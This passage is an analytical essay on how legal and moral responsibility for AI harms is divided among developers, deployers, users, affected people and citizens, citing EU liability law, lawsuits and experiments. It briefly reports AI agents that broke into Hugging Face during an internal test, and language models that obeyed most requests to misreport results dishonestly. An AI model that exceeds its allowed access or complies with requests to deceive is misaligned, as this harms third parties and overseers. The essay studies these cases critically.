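The developer's defence is narrow because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the developer knew. The Directive also keeps manufacturers liable if they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. For compensation, this closes much of the gap that Matthias described, since the customer doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted the exact answer. Member states may remove the defence for certain types of product.

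Makers of other safety tools face less risk of liability. A filter or monitor is part of the finished assistant, but a test suite or proof tool that engineers use before launch usually isn't, so it would be hard to call it a defective component. A laboratory that only sells testing provides a service, and the Directive doesn't cover services on their own. Someone who relied on the laboratory's report would normally have to prove fault, as Elisabeth Schmitt tried to do against the company that audited PIP.

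### Help with proving the case

The customer must still prove that the assistant was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm. She knows what the assistant told her, but the firms have nearly all the evidence about why it said that. The Directive therefore lets a court order a firm to disclose relevant evidence once she has presented a plausible claim. If the firm refuses, the court presumes that the assistant was defective.

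A court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the case is so technical that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving a defect or its link to her injury, she need only show that it is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The firm can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

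Reed and colleagues point out that firms that monitor their AI collect evidence against themselves. Disclosure only partly solves this problem, because a court can't order a firm to hand over records it never kept. But if the law required the product to keep logs and it didn't, the court presumes a defect. Requiring logs can therefore remove much of the advantage of not monitoring.

These rules put most of the cost on firms that have evidence about the product and some power to improve it. But if the developer is outside the EU, the customer can also sue an importer or the developer's authorised representative, either of which may know little about the model. This is hard on those firms, but it gives the customer someone in the EU to sue, and the firms can ask the developer for its test results before agreeing to import its product or represent it.

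### The liability law that the EU withdrew

The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't qualify by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a customer who loses money through an AI agent can't recover it under these rules, and that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses its agent causes. Companies can't claim, because only people have a right to compensation.

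The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a firm's fault led to the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

Some members of the European Parliament want to bring back the AI liability proposal that the Commission withdrew, partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face. In a debate in October 2026, the socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability law that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of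 rules. The Commission also defended its decision, according to Soares in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026).

Kokalari's reply doesn't answer the complaint. Fines under the AI Act go to the authorities, not to anyone who was harmed. Many of the Act's duties also won't start until December 2027 at the earliest. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't have helped Hugging Face either, because Hugging Face is a company and the agents that attacked it were taking an internal test.

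Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes the same gap in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). Uuk says large companies' experiments can harm people and European businesses that the law doesn't fully protect. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence under national law, but it would have to prove what happened inside OpenAI. Reviving just the proposal's rules on evidence would help with that.

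### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the same incident. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He argues that this is a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the community. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

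The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026), and Bonta calls it one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI can contest these allegations. Blycha and colleagues explain that, for harm to be foreseeable under negligence law, a firm need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. This is close to Thompson's standard for ignorance. OpenAI had warnings before the attack, so it would be difficult to call the attack unforeseeable.

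OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published reports and strengthened its safeguards. The comparison with other labs is a weak defence if they were all careless. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs at the time had none. The judges said that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution, and that courts decide what care requires.

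OpenAI had the evidence and the power to prevent the harm, since it designed the test and ran the computers. The state can also investigate in ways a single victim can't. But the remedies Boone describes wouldn't by themselves pay for Hugging Face's repairs.

Florida had sued OpenAI earlier in 2026. The Florida Attorney General also alleges a public nuisance and wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". A personal claim would prevent a leader from using the company to avoid liability, but it has to be based on what that leader did. Otherwise the court would be blaming the leader just for being in charge, which Thompson warned against.

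A draft federal law, the SAFE AI Act, would help outsiders more directly by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). This suits cases like the Hugging Face attack, where the developer controlled the agents and had no contract with the victim. It suits other cases less well. For example, a customer who gave an agent their bank account password and removed the spending limit might have had more power than the developer to prevent a loss. The bill was still a discussion draft in early December, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

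US courts may also hold toolmakers directly liable under existing law. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. Workday therefore couldn't end the case simply by arguing that employers made the decisions, though the court didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated.

### How a jury divided a fatal crash

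In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide fault between a supplier and a user by percentage. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driving system on, when he dropped a phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator and had taken their eyes off the road. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it wasn't designed for. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused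 to overturn the verdict.

Both faults were arguably necessary for the crash, so a Shapley calculation would have given each side half the responsibility. The jury could also consider how careless each side had been. Tesla also owed punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, so its total was far more than a third of the compensation.

Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of the damages in a case like this. If McGee couldn't pay his $86 million share, the victims would bear the loss. Under joint and several liability, they could have collected all $129 million from Tesla, and Tesla would then have had to recover McGee's share from him.

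The driver was best able to prevent this crash, by braking, but Tesla could do more to prevent the next one because it could change the software in every car. Tesla also had better access to the evidence. The victims' lawyers needed an outside expert to recover data from the car's computer after Tesla said it couldn't find the data. A rule that made only drivers pay would have given Tesla less reason to limit where people can use Autopilot or to keep good records.

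### How contracts move the cost

Under the Product Liability Directive, a contract clause that excludes or limits what a firm owes an injured person has no effect. Firms have more freedom to decide among themselves who finally bears the cost, and two kinds of clause are especially common.

A liability cap limits what one firm can claim from another, often to the fees it paid over the previous year. Under an indemnity, a model developer might promise to pay if its customer is sued for copyright infringement, while the customer promises to pay if the developer is sued over how the customer used the model.

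Under EU law, a larger manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree not to claim anything back from that company if the software proves defective. The aim is to encourage innovation by firms that one large claim could ruin.

Suppose the pharmacy chain has paid the injured customer €60,000. The filter firm is small, and the chain has agreed to claim nothing from it. The developer's contract caps its liability at last year's fees of €5,000. If the cap is valid under national law, the result is as follows.

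| Firm | Fair share | What it pays after the contracts apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | €20,000 | €5,000 |
| Filter firm | €20,000 | €0 |
| Pharmacy chain | €20,000 | €55,000 |

The customer receives full compensation, but the firm that knows least about the model and the filter pays over 90% of it. That firm can still limit the assistant or hire more pharmacists, but it can't retrain the model. The developer has only €5,000 at stake if it doesn't retrain the model either.

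A cap on liability can be fair. A developer that charges a few thousand euros a year can't insure every use its customers think of, and without a cap it might charge much more or refuse medical customers. The chain may have accepted the risk in return for a lower price, but it had a real choice only if it could compare suppliers and knew how often the model was wrong. A better contract would lift the cap for faults the supplier knew about and didn't disclose, since nobody else could have guarded against them. The chain could also refuse to give up its claims against the filter firm unless the firm shared its test results.

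Insurance can spread the cost, but insurers also need evidence to set a price. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for anyone who deploys an AI agent could discourage businesses from using agents if they can't practically manage or insure the risk. They propose registration and digital legal records to make that possible, so the warning supports their own proposal. The warning is still a good reason to require suppliers to share evidence before making deployers pay for everything.

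### Licences that forbid certain uses

Suppliers also use contracts to restrict what buyers do with their products. A developer's terms of use might ban medical advice, for example. If the pharmacy chain ignored the ban, it would have a weak claim against the developer. But the injured customer never agreed to those terms, and a court would ask how people could be expected to use the product. If the developer knew that pharmacies were using its model for questions about doses and kept selling to them, the ban would be a poor defense.

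One sentence in the terms may therefore free the original provider from having to help under Article 25 of the AI Act, but it won't necessarily protect a manufacturer from paying compensation under another EU law.

A supplier that runs the model on its own computers can enforce its terms by cutting a customer off, but it first has to notice the forbidden use, which is difficult if it stores few records or the customer works in secret. Someone who publishes a model or tool for download has less control. The licence for BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, forbids medical advice and several other uses, and requires people who pass the model on to include the same restrictions. But the researchers can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer, so to enforce the licence they would have to find out about the misuse and go to court.

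Toolmakers who use such licences may also lose some legal protection. The Directive describes free and open-source software as software with a licence that lets anyone run, copy and change it. A licence that forbids censorship or surveillance doesn't give everyone that freedom, so a researcher who publishes a filter under one might lose exemptions that a researcher who allows every use would keep. Lawmakers could avoid this perverse result by extending the exemptions to free tools whose licences forbid only a short list of seriously harmful uses.

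### Whether a supplier can hold a powerful customer to its terms

The US defence department signed a contract worth up to $200 million with Anthropic in July 2025. Anthropic did not allow the department to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and argued that a private supplier should not decide what the military may do.

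Anthropic refused to give way. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the department would label the company a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day. OpenAI accepted the wording about lawful purposes, but said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

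Anthropic went to court. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and the label, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for speaking out. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case. Neither court had yet made a final decision.

The dispute shows that a supplier can refuse to take part in uses it objects to, though refusing may be expensive and may not prevent those uses, because the customer can go elsewhere. An ordinary customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can only cancel its contract, but this one could also threaten the supplier's business with other customers. Few small toolmakers could survive such a threat or pay for two lawsuits.

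Even if the department had accepted the limits, Anthropic might have struggled to check that the department was following them, because much military work is secret and the department would have had nearly all the evidence. A supplier could ask for an independent inspector with a security clearance, or keep its own engineers involved in the work. Several suppliers that insisted on the same limits would also be harder to replace than one.

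The department had a point about who should decide, since voters didn't choose Anthropic's managers, and a supplier with worse values could use the same power to impose them. But "any lawful purpose" is a useful limit only if the law is adequate, and surveillance laws may not cover what AI can do with data the government can already buy. If Congress banned a use, the ban would apply whichever supplier the department chose.

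## What falls to users, affected people and citizens

Citizens have some responsibility for the rules on AI, because Congress is more likely to ban a use of it if voters ask. As users, the same people have some responsibility for what they type and what they do with the answer. Affected people who never chose to use a system have almost no control over it, so the main question is what others owe them.

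### Typing, trusting and ignoring warnings

Users often know things that none of the firms can. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a report on a discussion among people from industry, government and universities in Singapore, encourages users to accept some responsibility, especially for what they type. That seems right for facts only the user knows. If the pharmacy's assistant had asked the customer what else she was taking and she had hidden the cold remedy, she would have been largely responsible for the overdose. But she met that responsibility by telling the assistant about the remedy.

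A user who ignores a warning is at fault only if the warning was useful. "Answers may contain errors" appears under right and wrong answers alike, so the customer can't use it to decide which ones to doubt. If she had read "This dose doesn't count paracetamol in your other medicines", she would have known exactly what to check. She would then share responsibility with the firms if she took the full dose anyway. People who deliberately word a question to get round a safeguard have less excuse, because they know the firm is trying to stop them.

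It is harder to say when users are wrong to trust an answer. Norhashim reports the view that people trust AI too much because they feel remote from its controls, though the roundtable produced no measurements. Firms also encourage that trust. In the Air Canada case, the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct refund policy, which the customer could have read, but the tribunal saw no reason he should have known that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another wasn't. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat an AI agent as acting for whoever deploys it, just as it holds a company liable for mistakes in summaries by writers it employs. On that view, believing a company's chatbot is the same as believing its staff.

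### Google's argument that users can check

LG München I (2026), a ruling by a Munich regional court that made news in June 2026, rejected a broader version of the same defence. The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. In January, anyone who searched for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam" could read in the summary that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, trapped customers in subscriptions and often changed its name. Google's system had apparently confused the publisher with other companies, although none of the linked pages connected them.

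Google argued that users could follow the links, and that they knew they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but ruled that whoever makes a false statement is normally still liable even if readers could disprove it. German courts already take this approach to newspaper front pages, because many people read no further. The summary made sense on its own and contained no warning that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. The court added that the summaries would lose much of their value if people had to check every link.

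Some evidence also suggests that checking wouldn't work very well. An analysis by the AI startup Oumi, cited in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), found that 91% of answers in AI Overviews were correct, so a user would have to check about eleven answers, on average, to find one mistake. The pages Google linked to also failed to support 56% of the correct answers, so even a diligent user often couldn't have confirmed them.

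Two related publishing companies brought the suit, not users, so the ruling has limited bearing on users' responsibility. A searcher who believes the summary loses little, perhaps a magazine subscription, while the publisher loses a customer and can't make searchers click on the links. The ruling is therefore strongest as a reason firms can't use one person's carelessness as a defence against another person's claim. It doesn't settle whether users who hurt themselves by trusting an answer are partly at fault. The pharmacy's customer had more reason to check than someone looking up a publisher, because she was going to swallow the tablets, but people reasonably expect a pharmacy to be careful about doses.

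The Munich ruling is only an interim injunction forbidding Google to repeat the claims. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is set to appeal and again told The Decoder that "people can dig deeper and verify." But *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes similar decisions by courts in Hamburg, Frankfurt and Hamm, which relied on different German laws. The Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, whose ruling would carry more weight than the Munich court's.

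### When users ask a machine to cheat

Users have much more control when they tell an AI system what to do than when they read its answers. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how people use that control when they can profit from a lie. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six for every roll earned the most. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report them, and instructed the program in one of three ways.

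| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | About 95% |
| A program that followed rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program that learned from examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports, which were honest, partly false or all sixes | About 50% |
| A program that pursued a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

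The results were nearly the same in a first study of 597 people and a second of 801, who could refuse to use the program. Köbis and colleagues had expected less honesty from participants who used examples or goals, because they never had to spell out a lie. They hadn't expected honesty to drop from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules.

Part of the difference may come from how Köbis and colleagues counted honesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings was honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers that participants or their programs reported. The money was also trivial, at most 60 cents, and people might behave better or worse if they could gain more.

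A participant who chose "maximize profit" cannot easily blame the program for the lying, because the program could raise the profit only by reporting false numbers. Those who chose examples to train the program could hardly claim ignorance either. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a program trained on each set would do, the most common answers were right. Vague instructions therefore made it easier to avoid thinking about a lie that people could still foresee. A manager who tells an AI agent to "get the best price, whatever it takes" should expect it to mislead somebody, and is responsible if it does.

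Interface designers share some of this responsibility, since people cheated far more on the same task with a dial than with written rules. Klenk would say that the dial affords cheating, because it makes cheating more comfortable. Köbis and colleagues advise designers to avoid interfaces that help people claim not to know what the machine will do. The dial could, for example, display the sentence "At this setting, the program will report higher numbers than you rolled." Designers could also continue to let people do the task themselves, or make that the default. In two later studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

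Those later studies used ordinary language, as most people now do with AI. In one, 390 participants wrote instructions for the die task, both for a human assistant and for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no clear sign that people asked it more of the machine. But when the instructions called for reporting only sixes, the language models obeyed about 95% of the time, while many of the humans reported honestly, even though they lost money by refusing. In the other study, which involved declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, the models obeyed about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, humans obeyed between 25% and 40% of such requests.

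The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current models. Reminding the tested models that dishonesty is wrong helped somewhat. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best, but developers can't write a separate ban for every lie a user might request. If an AI agent won't refuse, the other people affected lose the protection that a reluctant employee used to give them. The user's honesty and the developer's work on getting models to refuse then matter more.

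### When the nearest person takes the blame

People can also get more blame than their control over a machine justifies. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system's reputation and the people who designed and managed it.

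Elish's main historical example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the readings suggested there was too much, so the operators switched off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

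Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse. But the designers had given them misleading instruments, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. To save money, managers had also told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Under the knowledge and freedom conditions for blame, the operators had better excuses than the designers and managers whose decisions had put them in that position.

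Elish begins with a more recent case, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona in March 2018. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone, because federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. But they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to counter the boredom of watching a machine that usually works.

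The pharmacist who has to check five hundred answers an hour is in a similar position. The chain can truthfully say that a professional was supposed to review every answer, and the pharmacist's name will be on the record. A firm that puts a person in charge of a machine should be able to show that the person has the time, information and authority to correct it, because otherwise the review mainly provides someone to blame.

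A few well-known accidents can't establish how often this happens, and the idea can be overused. The driver in *Benavides*, for example, who reached for a dropped phone while pressing the accelerator, had plenty of control over the car. A person's share of the blame should fit what they could have known and done.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Experiments can test whether people blame machines less than humans. Awad, Levine and their colleagues (2020) asked people in the United States about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In their first study, with 786 participants, each car had a main driver and a second driver to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death.

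In one kind of crash, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on the second driver, whether human or machine. In the other kind, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both made a mistake. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives average ratings for blame and causation combined.

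| Main driver | Second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

In this study, the human's blame rating hardly depends on whether the other driver is a human or a machine. The machine's rating is 11 to 15 points lower when it shares the car with a human than with another machine, although it makes the same mistake.

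The size of the effect is uncertain. When both drivers made mistakes, the human's rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's in each of the first two studies, but less than 3 points higher in the largest one, which had 2,000 participants. The direction was the same every time, so the finding is probably real, but a gap of less than 3 points might make little difference in a courtroom.

The experiments also provide little evidence of how people would divide blame within a supply chain. In the second study, some participants rated the car and others the company that made it, and Awad and Levine combined their answers. A low rating might mean that people forgave the company, or that they found it odd to blame a car. In a further study, some participants answered questions about a programmer, but none of these comparisons separates the developer of the driving software from a company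 that bought it and put it on the road.

These ratings describe how people assign blame, which may not be how they should assign it. In the crashes where both drivers erred, either one could have saved the pedestrian, so Chockler and Halpern's measure would give each a degree of responsibility of 1. Since a machine can't deserve blame, its share should pass to the people who built it or put it on the road, instead of disappearing because a human was also in the car.

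Participants even put some blame on people who had done nothing. In the second study, the human inside a fully automated car got a blame rating of about 30, although the machine did all the driving. Awad and colleagues suggest that passengers may seem to accept some responsibility just by getting in. That is a weak reason for blame, since it would also apply to a taxi passenger. The rating may also overstate how much participants blamed the human, because drivers who made no mistake usually got about 20.

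If jurors think the same way, manufacturers will pay too little when a human has also made a mistake, and will have less reason to improve their products. Awad and colleagues compare this with American car makers before the 1960s. People blamed crashes on bad driving, so the makers did little to protect passengers until the law required cars in which people could survive a crash. Awad and colleagues conclude that national safety rules may work better than leaving the standards to juries. The argument seems sound even if the bias is small, because a jury sees only one crash at a time and the human's mistake is usually the easiest part to understand. Judges could also tell jurors to consider the driver only after deciding what the company should have done.

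### What affected people are owed

The pedestrian in Arizona had no part in the arrangement between Uber and its safety driver. Her family might have wanted compensation or punishment, but they could also reasonably ask why the car didn't stop. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) starts from questions like this one. The usual conditions for blame concern the person who acted, and Coeckelbergh adds that the person *to whom* somebody is responsible may demand reasons.

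This gives firms a further reason to make AI explainable, besides the usual one that people can't use a system responsibly if they don't understand what it is doing. Suppose a firm's filter blocks an answer to a mother who has asked whether her son's rash is dangerous, and she loses half a day before finding a doctor. Telling her that the filter is right 98% of the time wouldn't explain why it failed her. On Coeckelbergh's view, she is owed that explanation even if the firm can run the filter perfectly well without it.

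The explanation has to come from people. If the mother asked the chatbot why it hadn't answered, it might produce a plausible story, but nobody would have taken responsibility for the story or the mistake. A useful explanation doesn't need to be very technical. The customer with liver damage could understand that the model had missed the paracetamol in her cold remedy, that the filter checked one medicine at a time and that no pharmacist had read the answer. She would probably also want to know what the chain had changed since.

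Long supply chains make such explanations hard to put together. Coeckelbergh adds "many things" to the problem of many hands, because a sensor, a program and a badly maintained part can fail in combination. Investigators must find out who was responsible for each and when, which requires records. The injured person also needs someone to ask, since she may never have heard of the filter firm and each firm could otherwise send her to the next. The deployer is the natural choice because it dealt with her directly and can get answers from its suppliers.

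Firms may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian customer who couldn't get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It ruled that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible account of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the two sides' interests. This is a good compromise, because the customer needs the reasons for the refusal more than the formula.

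Affected people sometimes have to help find the mistakes. The Munich publishers complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. LG München I considered whether a firm might have to check a particular statement only after someone complains, but didn't need to decide because the publishers had complained. The court said the duty to check shouldn't be limited to obvious errors, since Google could compare its summary with the linked pages.

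Waiting for complaints may be fair when a firm produces far more text than its staff could read, but only if complaining is easy. Even then, complaints can't be the only safeguard, because a business can't complain about a false summary it has never seen, and a job applicant may not know that a program turned them down. The firm has to look for such errors itself, for example by testing a sample of searches about small companies.

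### What citizens share

Some harms come from systems in which nobody has clearly done wrong. Suppose most large employers in a city buy the same program for screening job applicants. Each has a lawful reason to use it, and rejection by any one of them does an applicant little damage. But an applicant the program scores badly may not get an interview anywhere, even though no single employer has shut that person out of work.

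The political philosopher Iris Marion Young called harms of this kind "structural injustice". Her main example was clothing from sweatshops. Someone who buys a cheap shirt hasn't mistreated a worker, but the purchase helps sustain a market in which factories compete by paying very little. In her "social connection model", which she set out most fully in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), everyone whose actions help keep such a system going shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking. Young didn't think ordinary shoppers deserved blame for the sweatshops, but she thought they should work with others to do something about them.

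She didn't expect the same from everyone, and proposed four considerations for deciding what a person or organisation should do. They could apply to the hiring program as follows.

| Consideration | What it means | Who it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Power | How much one can influence the system | The software firm, which can change how the program scores people, and its biggest customers |
| Privilege | How much one benefits from the system and can afford to change | Applicants whom the program favours, who can object at little cost |
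| Interest | How much one stands to gain from a change | Rejected applicants, who also know best what went wrong |
| Collective ability | Whether one belongs to a group that can already act together | Trade unions and student associations, which can collect members' experiences and approach employers |

The most surprising of these is interest, because it gives some responsibility to the victims. Young argued that reforms designed without victims often fail, and that victims have the strongest motive to keep pushing for change. It would still be unfair to ask much of someone who is unemployed and has no influence, so in practice power should usually count for more than interest.

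One objection is that the public can't have a responsibility because it has no leader, no meetings and no way of making a decision. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* supports part of this objection. It argues that responsibility is truly collective only if the group has its own identity, intentions and actions, and if these arise from what its members intend and do. Only people who act jointly meet both conditions, and a country's AI users don't act jointly.

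But that argument concerns who deserves blame for the past, and Young was writing about duties for the future. Her model also doesn't need the public to be an agent. Each person has their own responsibility, which they can meet only by working with others, so their first step may be to start or join a group. Young leaves unclear how much is enough. A parent with two jobs can't campaign about clothing, hiring software and chatbots all at once, and Young accepted that people must choose between causes. This makes it very hard to say that any particular citizen has failed in their duty.

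A more worrying objection is that firms can use talk of shared responsibility to excuse themselves. In 1971 an American television advertisement by Keep America Beautiful told viewers, "People start pollution. People can stop it." The organisation had been founded with support from can and bottle makers, and its message drew attention to people who littered rather than to companies that sold throwaway packaging. An AI company could do the same by paying for lessons in spotting chatbot errors while opposing rules on how many errors its chatbot may make.

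Young answered that her model adds to ordinary liability rather than replacing it. A firm that carelessly sells a dangerous filter still owes compensation, even if many citizens could have campaigned for better filters. She also expects more of those with more power, so firms have more to do than their customers. In a foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum thought that Young was too reluctant to blame. If people have a duty to act and do nothing for years, that neglect is now in the past, and it seems odd to say that they deserve no blame for it. Nussbaum's point is convincing, especially for powerful organisations. If the maker of the hiring program learned of the problem in 2024 and had done nothing by 2026, it would be to blame for the delay even if nobody had been at fault at the start.

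Japan's 2025 law to promote AI research and use gives citizens a duty to try to understand AI better, take more interest in it, and cooperate with national and local government AI policies. It also gives responsibilities to the state, local authorities, research institutions and businesses that use AI. These businesses must cooperate with government policies, whereas citizens need only try to, but the law sets no fines for either.

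The clause recognises citizens' part in how a country uses AI, and a public that understands chatbots better may be less likely to trust a wrong dose from one. Despite the clause, injured customers can still sue firms under Japan's ordinary liability laws. But cooperating with the government is a much narrower duty than the one Young had in mind. She expected citizens to criticise governments too, since official policies may be part of the problem. The duty is also the same for a pensioner who has never used a chatbot as for the head of a large trade union.

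A clause closer to Young's model would require more of those with more influence and give everyone else practical ways to take part. For example, it could require the government to consult patients' groups before allowing chatbots to advise on medicines, and to publish its reasons if it rejected the groups' advice. The customer with liver damage could then join such a group and tell it what had happened to her, which would be more useful than taking a general interest in AI.
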